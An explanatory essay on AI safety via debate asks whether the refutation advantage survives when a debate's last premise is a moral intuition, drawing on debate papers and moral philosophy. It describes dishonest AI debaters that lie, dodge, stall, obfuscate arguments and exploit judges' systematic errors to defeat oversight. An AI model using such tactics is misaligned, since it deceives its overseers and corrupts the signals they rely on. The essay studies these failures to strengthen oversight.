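# Does truth keep its refutation advantage in AI debate when the premises are moral intuitions?

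## What is the refutation advantage, and what does it depend on?

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The hope is that honest argument is the best way to win, so that a person can reward the system that gives the right answer even if they could never have worked it out themselves.

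People usually steer a model by showing a person its output and asking whether it is good. This works for a robot's backflip, which people can recognise even if they can't do one themselves. It fails when the output has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether the criticism is right. The first system therefore needs a chance to reply and the second a chance to answer, and continuing this exchange leads to a debate.

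In the debate game, two debaters see a question and each gives an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

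Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she has lost, even though the debaters have left out nearly everything they could have said about Alaska and Bali. Switching to Hawaii would not save her, because changing an answer counts as conceding. The debate follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from that line only because each debater picked the strongest move it could find.

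The method rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This refutation advantage means that, before a given judge, a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. It depends on the judge, since a lie that a chemist would reject may convince a jury. Irving and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the advantage exists, and they write that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does hold, they hope that debaters will be honest at the game's equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy alone.

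### Counting primes

The cleanest refutation in the paper concerns prime numbers. Irving and colleagues state it for ranges of any size, but a small example shows how it works. Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but will not run a hundred tests. So Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She says 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. Bob picks the half where her count is wrong, and she has to split that count again.

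| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 7 in 51–75, 4 in 76–100 |
| 51–75 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 51–62, 3 in 63–75 |
| 51–62 | 4 | 3 | 1 in 51–56, 3 in 57–62 |
| 57–62 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 57–59, 1 in 60–62 |
| 57–59 | 2 | 1 | she must name them |

Alice needs two primes from 57 to 59. One is 59, and since 58 is even, she says the other is 57. The judge finds that 57 = 3 × 19, so Alice loses. The judge has tested one number and checked five small sums.

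Alice had to hide her surplus prime somewhere, though she could have chosen 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13, and the debate would have ended there instead. If she had said 25, the correct count, Bob would have had no winning reply, because every half he picked would have contained exactly as many primes as she said. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes up to a million takes about twenty rounds.

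This lets a weak judge settle questions far harder than those it could answer alone. Without debaters, the judge can answer only questions in the complexity class P, which take a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the question. With perfect debaters, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class a computer can answer using an amount of memory that grows polynomially, however long the computation runs. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, because the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge never makes mistakes.

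Outside mathematics, debates narrow in a similar way, though less neatly. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one AI that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns a wrong value. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in production behaves differently. A person can then look up the version without understanding the program.

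### Five conditions

Five things made Alice's lie about the primes easy to expose. Irving and colleagues do not set them out as a list; the list is this report's analysis of their paper.

1. A false whole has a false part.
2. Debaters must stand by their commitments.
3. The exchange ends in few steps.
4. The judge's last check is reliable.
5. One located flaw decides the debate.

Because 15 and 11 add up to 26, they cannot both be right if 26 is wrong. But a false part helps Bob only if he can find it, and *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes arguments in which neither debater can. For example, a liar might claim that RSA-2048, an enormous number with two very large prime factors, has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above X. At least one of those claims is false, but an honest opponent who could reliably say which would be able to factor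 the number. Barnes and Christiano thought this trick was easy to spot, but they could build arguments with the same defect about every physics question they were using in debates between people. They called these obfuscated arguments.

Much of the later theory tries to repair this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule under which a debater loses if its case rests on an argument that tiny errors can overturn. Suppose that a claim stands if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of her 66, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If she says that 50 do, she may be lying about only one, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rule, he can win without finding it by showing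 that such a small error would overturn her argument.

A commitment is a claim that debaters have made and can't later withdraw or change without weakening their case. Alice's counts are the plainest kind of commitment because a number like 11 has only one meaning, whereas words can be ambiguous. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues replay the prime debate with a liar who says that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If the interval includes 5, the liar has counted 5 twice, and if it does not, the interval holds only 7. As long as the liar leaves the meaning open, it can adopt whichever reading suits the half under attack. Barnes and colleagues propose cross-examination, in which the honest debater (the one arguing for the correct answer) questions a copy of the liar saved at the moment of the claim, before the liar knew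 where the attack would come. They proposed this after watching people debate physics puzzles in free text. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered away from their weak points, and the debates stayed unreliable even when able judges spent about an hour on them.

The number of steps matters less than how much the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for any question within debate's theoretical reach, the judge need inspect only a small number of bits, around 20 for an input of a million. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a single faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it also assumes that there is a computation to write out. Beth Barnes, in an interview with Daniel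 Filan, described knowledge that doesn't fit this second assumption. A model may trust a rule of thumb because it worked on everything the model met in training, and a debate cannot go back through all of that each time the rule comes up. A losing debater may also prefer not to finish. Even the deliberately simple mathematical model in Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contains incentives to stall and to confuse the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the opinion still swings with the latest statement, the debate has not converged.

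The outcome of a debate finally depends on one premise, which the judge must accept or reject without further argument. "57 is prime" would serve a liar well as that premise because it is false but easy to believe. A judge who accepted it would hand Alice the win, whatever Bob had done earlier. Wrong verdicts may also do damage out of proportion to their number. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who do not know the judge's standard and have to learn it from verdicts. In ordinary learning problems of this type, the rate of mistakes can fall to the rate of bad feedback. For debate, Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which the best learner makes *d* mistakes under a perfect judge, but *k* corrupted verdicts force at least some fixed multiple of *d* × *k* mistakes. Since *d* can be arbitrarily large, a debater can still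 make frequent mistakes after training with a judge who is rarely wrong.

Under the scoring rule, a single flaw decides the debate, which is odd by human standards. Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving an opponent's points unanswered, but here Bob may ignore everything Alice got right, because 57 alone is enough to refute her total. Without this rule, a long argument would need a long refutation, and the liar could win by arguing at length. Irving and colleagues foresee that judges may resist the rule. If a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may be tempted to keep believing the other. They also acknowledge that the rule fits awkwardly with arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence.

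### An early test of commitment

The 2018 paper reports one experiment with machines, a toy that is now mainly of historical interest but isolates the effect of commitment rather well. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to name a digit from six of its non-black pixels picked at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two debaters could see the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had six. They could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them.

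The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit before play began, but only 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. With four pixels the gap was wider, at 85.2% against 59.7%. The honest debater did better against a committed liar even though the experimenters tried all nine possible lies on each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked.

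If a liar has declared that the digit is a 6, a debater arguing for a 5 can use its pixels to show the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink. If the liar hasn't declared a digit, the debater must rule out all nine others with the same few pixels.

The lies that succeeded also followed a pattern. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were scattered across the digits, but in debate they were concentrated on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect an artefact of the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. Still, we should expect such a pattern when a debater searches for a way to win, because the search will find any systematic error, meaning a mistake the judge makes repeatedly in the same direction.

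### The authors' doubt about moral questions

The judge can check claims about primes by computing, claims about library versions by looking them up, and claims about pixels by seeing them. According to OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), debaters who disagree close in on "simpler and simpler factual disputes". This also happens in another game in the paper. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that grass would show green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle she has drawn. Bob then has to invent another explanation, and the exchange continues until they reach a pixel that he cannot explain away. People who played the game informally found it extremely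 difficult to lie.

Irving and colleagues did not take this as evidence about ethics, writing that one can easily believe debate works for cats and dogs and remain "skeptical that debate works for complex moral questions". They worried in particular about whether human judges would be "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments". To test debate on value judgements, they proposed choosing a subject on which people answering alone tend to be biased, lengthening the debate from one step to two or three, and measuring whether the bias changes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does not test value judgements, since it keeps to domains with verifiable answers.

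## What changes when the last premise is a moral intuition?

Alice lost the prime debate because the judge could divide 57 by 3. Suppose she now claims that the right act is always the one that saves the most lives. Bob describes a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path, which would kill him. Alice's rule requires the push, and she can't drop the rule without conceding. Bob says that pushing the man would be wrong. They agree on who dies in each case, so the judge has no fact left to check. The outcome depends on whether the judge agrees with Bob that the push would be wrong.

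This debate narrowed even faster than the one about primes. But its final premise is a moral intuition, meaning a judgement that something is right, wrong, better or worse which seems true to a person who has not inferred it from other beliefs. Many moral opinions are not intuitions in this sense. For example, the view that the United States should not have invaded Iraq in 2003 rests on beliefs about weapons and likely deaths, so debaters could narrow the debate further to one of those beliefs. The premise "Enjoyment is better than suffering" has far fewer supporting beliefs for them to dispute.

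### Why an intuition might count as evidence

Both examples come from the philosopher Michael Huemer, in *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his book *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005). He treats an intuition as a kind of appearance, the way something seems when a person thinks about it, before any reasoning. Appearances differ from beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, one of two equal lines looks longer even to someone who has measured them. Huemer's principle of Phenomenal Conservatism holds that we may reasonably trust an appearance unless we have reason to doubt it. He says that anyone who argues against the principle relies on it, because an argument persuades only if its premises seem true to the listener. He adds that if we refused to trust intuition until we had independent proof of its reliability, we would have to demand the same proof for sight, memory and reasoning, and we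 could never meet that demand.

Huemer trusts intuitions provisionally, and some more than others. He thinks a clear, simple and widely shared intuition deserves more trust than a wavering one. He writes that everyone would divert a trolley away from five people and into a pile of sand, but that people are less certain about diverting it towards one person. When two intuitions conflict, he would keep the more obvious one.

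Shelly Kagan has more doubts about the comparison with sight. His essay "Thinking about Cases" (2001), summarised in the course handout *Motivating the Problem* (2007), examines the idea that judgements about cases test moral theories as observations test scientific ones. On this view, a moral philosopher gives up a rule that tells us to push the man, just as a chemist gives up a theory if the liquid in the test tube turns the wrong colour. Kagan agrees that being strongly inclined to believe an observation gives us some reason to accept it. But we also have a theory of the physical world that supports most of our observations and rules out only some. A moral theory would have to do the same for our intuitions, and it would have to explain how morality could have the features we intuitively attribute to it, not just sort our intuitions into patterns. Kagan thinks that no plausible theory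 can do this for most of them. He also thinks that people disagree widely about cases, and that we cannot explain this by saying that one side is morally colour-blind. He concludes that many of our intuitions about cases must be mistaken, though he is sceptical of theories that dismiss nearly all of them.

Huemer and Kagan both give an intuition some initial weight, but they disagree about how much it keeps. On Huemer's view, the judge may base a verdict on a clear intuition until the losing side gives a reason to doubt it. If Kagan is right, the judge already has a reason for doubt before the debate begins, but doesn't yet know which intuitions to distrust.

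David Lewis held a more deflationary view, writing in 1983 that "Our 'intuitions' are simply opinions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition*, 2012). This account has the advantage of simplicity, since it requires no new kind of mental state. Timothy Williamson adds that when he looks for such a state in himself, he finds only an inclination to believe. The usual objection is that intuitions can persist after belief has gone. For example, it still seems that taking one grain from a heap of sand must always leave a heap, even after we notice that this would make a single grain a heap. Huemer finds the same in ethics. Some philosophers hold a theory on which a surgeon should kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, but even they admit that this seems wrong. A follower of Lewis could reply that only a tendency to believe persists.

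If Lewis is right, an intuition has the same authority as any other opinion the judge holds with confidence. Alice could then complain that Bob has produced no evidence against her rule and has shown only that the judge disagrees with it. Harman (2010), in *Is it Reasonable to "Rely on Intuitions" in Ethics?*, gives Bob the start of an answer. She defends arguments from cases but thinks it deeply misleading to describe them as relying on intuitions, because they rely on ethical claims about the cases. Bob's premise is that pushing the man is wrong, and the judge can't establish this just by confirming that it seems wrong to them, which is a claim about their own mind.

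### Checking 57 and checking the footbridge

The last premise in a debate might be "57 is divisible by 3" or "it is wrong to push the man off the bridge". The judge can check the first by doing the division, by adding the digits (5 + 7 = 12, which is divisible by 3) or by dealing 57 coins into three equal piles. Someone who makes a mistake in the division is unlikely to make a matching one with the coins.

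No comparable method exists for the bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes to sceptics that we probably can't confirm the full range of philosophical intuitions independently, since nobody uses their senses to find out whether an act in an imagined case is right. Huemer replies that we can't check memory without relying on memory either, and that moral intuitions can be checked in some ways. The judge can ask whether the push seems wrong to other people, and whether the answer fits with what they think about the surgeon. This is a good reply to someone who says that no moral belief is ever justified, but it helps Bob less. He needs a second check that would probably give a different answer if the first were wrong, and asking other people won't provide one if they and the judge all grew up with the same prejudice.

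The judge's answer may also depend on which side it helps. A judge who badly wants Alice to win will still find that 57 divided by 3 is 19, but *The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) found that sympathies can affect answers about moral cases. Of 238 students surveyed, 87% said that a victim's race should not matter when deciding whether to harm one person for a greater good. Another 88 students then read a version of the footbridge case in which someone throws a man in front of a trolley to save a hundred people. For half of them, the man was Tyrone Payton and the hundred were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the other half, he was Chip Ellsworth III and the hundred were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The more liberal students gave stronger support to sacrificing one person to save many when the victim was Chip. The more conservative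 students showed no reliable difference, but in a later study conservatives were readier to accept unintended civilian deaths when the dead were Iraqis than when they were Americans.

The evidence from these studies is modest. The difference between liberals and conservatives had a p-value of 0.03 in both the trolley study and a follow-up with 176 participants, which used a sinking lifeboat and varied only the victim's name. The studies also measured sympathy for people in a story, which may work differently from a judge's sympathy for a debater's conclusion. Still, debaters choose which stories the judge hears. When Uhlmann and colleagues showed people both versions in turn, liberals let the name affect their first judgement and then gave the same judgement for the second version. A debater who presents the first case might similarly set the principle that the judge feels bound to apply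 afterwards.

Philosophers disagree about the bridge in a way that two people who can divide won't disagree about 57. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey of philosophers, 56% of the 1,740 who answered accepted or leaned towards not pushing, 22% favoured pushing, and 23% gave some other answer. Two of them drawn at random would both say "push" or both say "don't push" about 36% of the time.

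These figures may overstate the disagreement in intuitions. The survey asked what one ought to do, and a philosopher may answer "push" because a theory supports it, while feeling that it is wrong. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The same qualitative pattern appeared in every country, but the strength of the preferences varied substantially between countries. So two judges may share an intuition but give different verdicts, and the outcome of the debate depends on the verdict. The footbridge is a hard case. Judges would agree far more often that enjoyment is better than suffering, but they would still have no second method for confirming it.

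### What counts as a lie

Nobody needed to define a lie in the prime debate, because "57 is prime" is false, the judge would reject it after checking, and Alice, who could factor 57, did not believe it. A moral claim can meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, a debater in a slaveholding society might tell a judge who owns slaves that one person may own another.

If a lie is a moral falsehood, this debater is lying as long as slavery is permissible for no one, whatever the judge thinks. Kovařík and Carey use the corresponding idea in their mathematical model of debate, which scores each answer by how far it deviates from the truth about the world. The model applies to ethics only if there are moral truths for answers to deviate from. Moral realists believe there are. In the PhilPeople survey, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% accepted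 or leaned towards anti-realism. In this sense of lying, it is very ambitious to claim that truth has a refutation advantage, because the claim implies that false moral claims have weaknesses that even this judge, with this upbringing, can be brought to see.

A lie could instead be a claim that the judge would reject after reflection. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell adopt a similar standard in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They set aside what is objectively good because nobody can yet use it as a target for training. They say the right answer could be the one a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together. By this standard, the debater in the slaveholding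 society is lying only if the judge would reject slavery after reflection.

On this reading, the refutation advantage means that a short debate tends to bring the judge to the view they would reach after long reflection. This requires no moral truth beyond the judge's own standards, but it means the same claim can be a lie before one judge and not before another. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to survive reflection, and they are unsure whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. Huemer instead uses reflective equilibrium as a method for finding out what is true, so on his view the same claims should usually count as lies in the first two senses.

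In everyday use, a lie is something the speaker doesn't believe. A debater trained on the books of a slaveholding society might sincerely hold that slavery is permissible, and it would not be lying if it said so. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) concerns this sense of lying, since it compares what language models argue with what they believed beforehand. A refutation advantage in this sense would mean that insincere arguments are easier to expose than sincere ones. Even if that were true, the judge would learn only what the debater believes. On a question with no answer key, the honest debater is the one arguing for the answer it believes, and that answer may be wrong. Evidence for this kind of advantage is therefore weak evidence for the other two, because debates that always exposed insincerity could still end in a verdict for slavery.

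Debate research has also moved partly from asking which answer is true to asking which is better. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes learning people's values by asking them whether an action or outcome is better or worse. "Better" then covers both facts and values. For a system that learns what to say, "rain falls from clouds" and "rain is good for plants" might both count as better statements. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* collected 300 subjective questions, 250 from sets of scenarios used to study moral judgement and 50 on contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

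A refutation achieves less when the question is which answer is better. Once Bob shows that 57 is not prime, he has refuted Alice's total of 26. But if he finds a real flaw in her holiday plan, the judge still has to compare the two plans, because his may have a worse flaw.

### Human judgement as an oracle

The theory of debate allows for judgements that nobody can break down further. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a question yes or no in a single step. A written procedure, *M*, determines when to consult the oracle, *O*, and how to use its answers. Together they produce an answer, *M*ᴼ(*x*), to a question *x*. Running the whole procedure might take an enormous number of human judgements, and the debate is meant to find out what it would produce while asking for only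 a few.

The original theory gave debaters unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater needs little more computation than the procedure that answers the question, the judge needs much less, and the honest debater still wins against an opponent with unlimited power. Suppose Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. If the procedure's answer is yes, an honest Alice must win with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does. If it is no, an honest Bob must keep Alice's chance of winning to *s* or less, whatever she does. Since *c* is above one half and *s* is below it, the honest debater is more likely to win whichever answer the procedure gives. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as a formal version of the wish that it should be "easier to tell the truth than to lie", so in this setting the refutation advantage can be proved.

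If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0. The judge again checks only the step that Bob disputes and, if that step requires human judgement, asks a person. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the procedure is.

Real people vary in their answers, so a second version of the theorem uses an oracle that answers yes with some probability. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

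We can put the footbridge into the same protocol. Suppose the instruction is to reject any plan that wrongs someone, and the raters are the philosophers in the 2020 survey. An honest Alice would say a rater has a 56% chance of objecting to the push. Bob could not beat her by arguing that the push is really wrong, or really right, because the judge only compares her number with the raters' answers.

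This version guarantees a *c* of 3/5 and an *s* of 2/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. It also requires that small changes in the oracle's probabilities can't add up to a large change in the final answer. *K* measures how sensitive the procedure is to such changes, and the theorem shows that the number of human answers needed grows with *K*², not with the length of the procedure. The constants are large enough that even when *K* is 1, the published protocol takes millions of human answers to settle one disputed step, so nobody would run it as written.

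Nobody can write human judgement down as a formula, so the proofs have to work for any oracle. Some proofs about weak verifiers need such a formula. For example, a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that debate can settle, but the proof turns logic into algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The verifier then catches a cheating prover by evaluating the algebra at other numbers, such as 7. Human judgement can't be evaluated this way, because a person can tell us whether a push is wrong when "it saves five people" is true or false, but not when its truth value is 7.

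In complexity theory, a result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The single-prover theorem does not relativise, and Irving argued in June 2025 that results about debate need to. Two competing debaters do not need the algebra, because they narrow their dispute to an ordinary question that the judge can put to the oracle unchanged. *How to Avoid Debate* has since offered single-prover protocols that also work with an oracle.

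The proof holds for every oracle, whether or not the oracle is right, so it also holds for the slaveholding judge. If that judge answers yes to "may a person own another?", the procedure takes that answer as given, and the theorem guarantees that the debater who faithfully reports the result wins. A debater who says slavery is wrong loses and counts as dishonest under the theorem's definition.

Of the three senses of lying, this definition is closest to asserting what the judge would reject after reflection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their result as a way to verify, with little human judgement, whatever people could verify by extremely extensive reflection. But in the model, reflection means combining many answers by a fixed procedure, and the oracle that gives those answers also stays fixed. A person moving towards reflective equilibrium may see what a principle implies and withdraw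 an earlier judgement about a case. The model can represent this only by including the argument in the question. "Is it wrong to push the man?" and "Is it wrong to push the man, given that you would divert the trolley towards him?" are separate queries that the oracle may answer differently, so whoever writes the procedure has to decide which one to ask.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the oracle is likely to be flawed in practice. Averaging many answers reduces random variation but not systematic error, and they leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that is wrong about some questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treat such errors as a weak point of debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists "good human input" as a separate assumption, meaning that people's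 answers must reward correct claims reliably enough. We can test that assumption for arithmetic by comparing people's answers with a calculator's, but for the footbridge we could compare them only with more intuitions or with theories that themselves rest on intuitions.

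## Which moral positions can still be refuted in a few steps?

A judge can't look up the answer to the footbridge case, but most moral arguments also contain claims that don't rest on intuition. Debaters can get a fact wrong, draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, or contradict themselves. The judge can often confirm such a mistake without taking a view on the moral question.

### Facts and inferences

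Suppose Alice argues that a charity should stop giving away mosquito nets because families use them for fishing. Bob cites a survey whose staff visited 1,000 homes and found the nets hanging over beds in 900. If Alice disputes the survey, the debate narrows to how the staff chose the homes or what they counted, and it ends when someone looks at the records. Alice and Bob both assume that preventing malaria is good, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether it is.

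Bob has refuted Alice's reason, but her conclusion could still be true. For example, free nets might be ruining local shopkeepers. This matters less in debate than in ordinary conversation, because a debater who wants to win will open with the best reason available. If the fishing argument was the best Alice could find, its refutation is some evidence that the charity should carry on.

An argument can also fail because its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, even if they are true. Alice argues that parents have a right to choose their child's name, so they can't do wrong in choosing it. Bob replies that citizens have a right to vote for any candidate, and it doesn't follow that nobody ever votes wrongly. The judge only has to see that someone could accept this right and still criticise a vote without contradicting themselves, even if the judge thinks no vote is wrong. Alice might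 answer that she was assuming that nobody does wrong by exercising a right. This makes the argument valid, but the assumption is sweeping, and Bob can ask her what it implies in other cases.

### A debater's own verdicts

When Bob attacked the rule about saving the most lives, he needed the judge to agree that pushing the man would be wrong. He would not have needed this if Alice had agreed. Suppose she claims that people must never break a promise. Bob describes someone on the way to a lunch they promised to attend who sees a child drowning in a pond and can save the child only by missing the lunch. Alice says this person ought to save the child. The judge can see that she has approved of breaking a promise, whatever view of promises the judge holds, if any.

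Alice will want to add an exception for saving lives. The game treats a changed answer as a concession, with some reason, since the honest debater in the MNIST experiment won more often when the liar had to commit. But people also improve their moral principles by finding exceptions to them, so the rule penalises an honest debater who has merely spoken too broadly. An honest debater can avoid this by claiming only that people should normally keep promises, but a dishonest one can do the same, and "normally" leaves room for any counterexample Bob raises. Bob would do better to ask for the exceptions before he describes the pond.

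Debaters can also contradict themselves without stating a principle. Alice says that a doctor must tell Mr Smith that he has cancer but may hide the same diagnosis from Mrs Jones. Bob asks what the difference is. If Alice offers none, she loses, provided the judge accepts that two cases must differ in some way to deserve different verdicts.

Alice can usually point to a difference, because no two cases are exactly alike. She might say that Mrs Jones is more anxious. Whether anxiety matters is a moral question, and the judge may have only an intuition about it. Bob can put off that question by asking whether it would also be acceptable for the doctor to hide the diagnosis from Mr Smith if he were just as anxious. If Alice says no, anxiety was not the difference that mattered. If she says yes, she has accepted a rule about anxious patients, and Bob can look for an anxious patient she wouldn't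 apply it to. He can test each new difference she offers in the same way, but he can't force a contradiction if she is willing to accept every consequence.

### Principles that cannot all hold

Sometimes each of a debater's claims is plausible, but they cannot all be true. The best-known example in ethics is Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, published in 1984, which compares populations of different sizes. In the small version below, the numbers measure how well a life goes for the person living it. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for that person, so a life at 4 is worth living, though much worse than a life at 10.

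| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | 100 people at 10 and 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 people at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

Alice thinks A+ is at least as good as A, because it contains the same 100 excellent lives and another 100 that are worth living. She thinks B is better than A+, because its members are better off on average and all equally well off. She also thinks A is better than B, because everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B. Finally, she accepts that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

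Bob needs two steps to refute Alice. She says that A is better than B and that B is better than A+, so by transitivity A is better than A+. But she also says that A+ is at least as good as A, and these can't both be true. The weaker claim that A+ is no worse than A fails too, because if A is better than A+, then A+ is worse than A. The judge can check this without knowing how to compare populations.

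Alice might accept that B is better than A, since 200 people at 8 is not a terrible outcome. Bob can then repeat the argument from B. He adds as many people again, each with 40% of the present welfare, and then replaces everyone with the same number of people at 80% of the present welfare. Each round doubles the population and cuts each person's welfare by a fifth. After eleven rounds, counting the first, there are 204,800 people with a welfare of about 0.86 each. If Alice accepts every round, she has to say that this enormous, barely contented population is better than A.

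This resembles, on a smaller scale, what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. In his statement of it, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

If Alice refuses to say that the final population is better than A, she has to reject one of the eleven rounds, and Bob can find it with at most four questions. He asks whether the population about halfway along is better than A, then repeats the question for the half in which her answer must change. When he used this search to find the surplus prime, it ended at 57, which the judge could divide. Here it might end at the eighth round, where 12,800 people at about 2.1 are replaced by 25,600 at about 1.7. Alice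 must then deny that this change is an improvement and explain how it differs from the move from A to B, which she accepted.

### An impossibility theorem

Some philosophers escape the paradox by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) therefore proves a more general result that does not assume the conclusion is false. It shows that no transitive ranking of populations can satisfy five conditions, each of which most people would find hard to deny. Stated informally, and with other things equal, the conditions are as follows.

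| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, that one is better. |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | For some number of people, giving them all very good lives instead of barely good ones is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off. |
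| Non-Elitism | Making one well-off person slightly worse off is at least as good as not doing so, if it raises enough worse-off people to the same new level. |
| Weak Non-Sadism | Some number of people with bad lives would be no better an addition than any number of people with lives worth living. |
| Weak Quality Addition | Adding some number of people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number with terrible lives together with any number whose lives are barely worth living. |

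The condition Weak Quality Addition replaces the claim that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but give suffering extra weight, and so deny that any number of barely good lives can make up for terrible ones. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of their welfare, violates the condition because enough barely good lives can outweigh any amount of suffering.

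The proof compares two populations. In the first, some people have excellent lives and others have bad ones. The second is larger, and everyone in it has a life barely worth living.

Weak Non-Sadism implies that the mixed population gets no worse if we replace its bad lives with a great many lives barely worth living. We can then apply Non-Elitism repeatedly to lower the excellent lives almost to the bottom while raising enough of the others a little. The result is the larger population, which is therefore at least as good as the mixed one.

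The remaining conditions lead to the opposite answer. If we raise everyone with a bad life in the mixed population to a low positive level, but lower some of the excellent lives to that level too, General Non-Extreme Priority implies that the change is no improvement, provided enough excellent lives are lowered. Weak Quality Addition, together with the priority condition, implies that then replacing the remaining excellent lives with a large number of lives at the same low level is no improvement either. Everyone is now at this low level, which is still slightly above that of anyone in the larger population, and Arrhenius chooses the numbers so that the two populations are the same size. By Egalitarian Dominance, the larger population is worse than this one, and therefore worse than the mixed population.

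The proof takes about a dozen pages of lemmas, but the judge in a debate would not need to follow them all. If Alice accepts the five conditions and denies the conclusion, her opponent can make her identify the line of the proof she thinks fails, and the judge can check that line. So this kind of refutation has most of the features that made the prime debate work.

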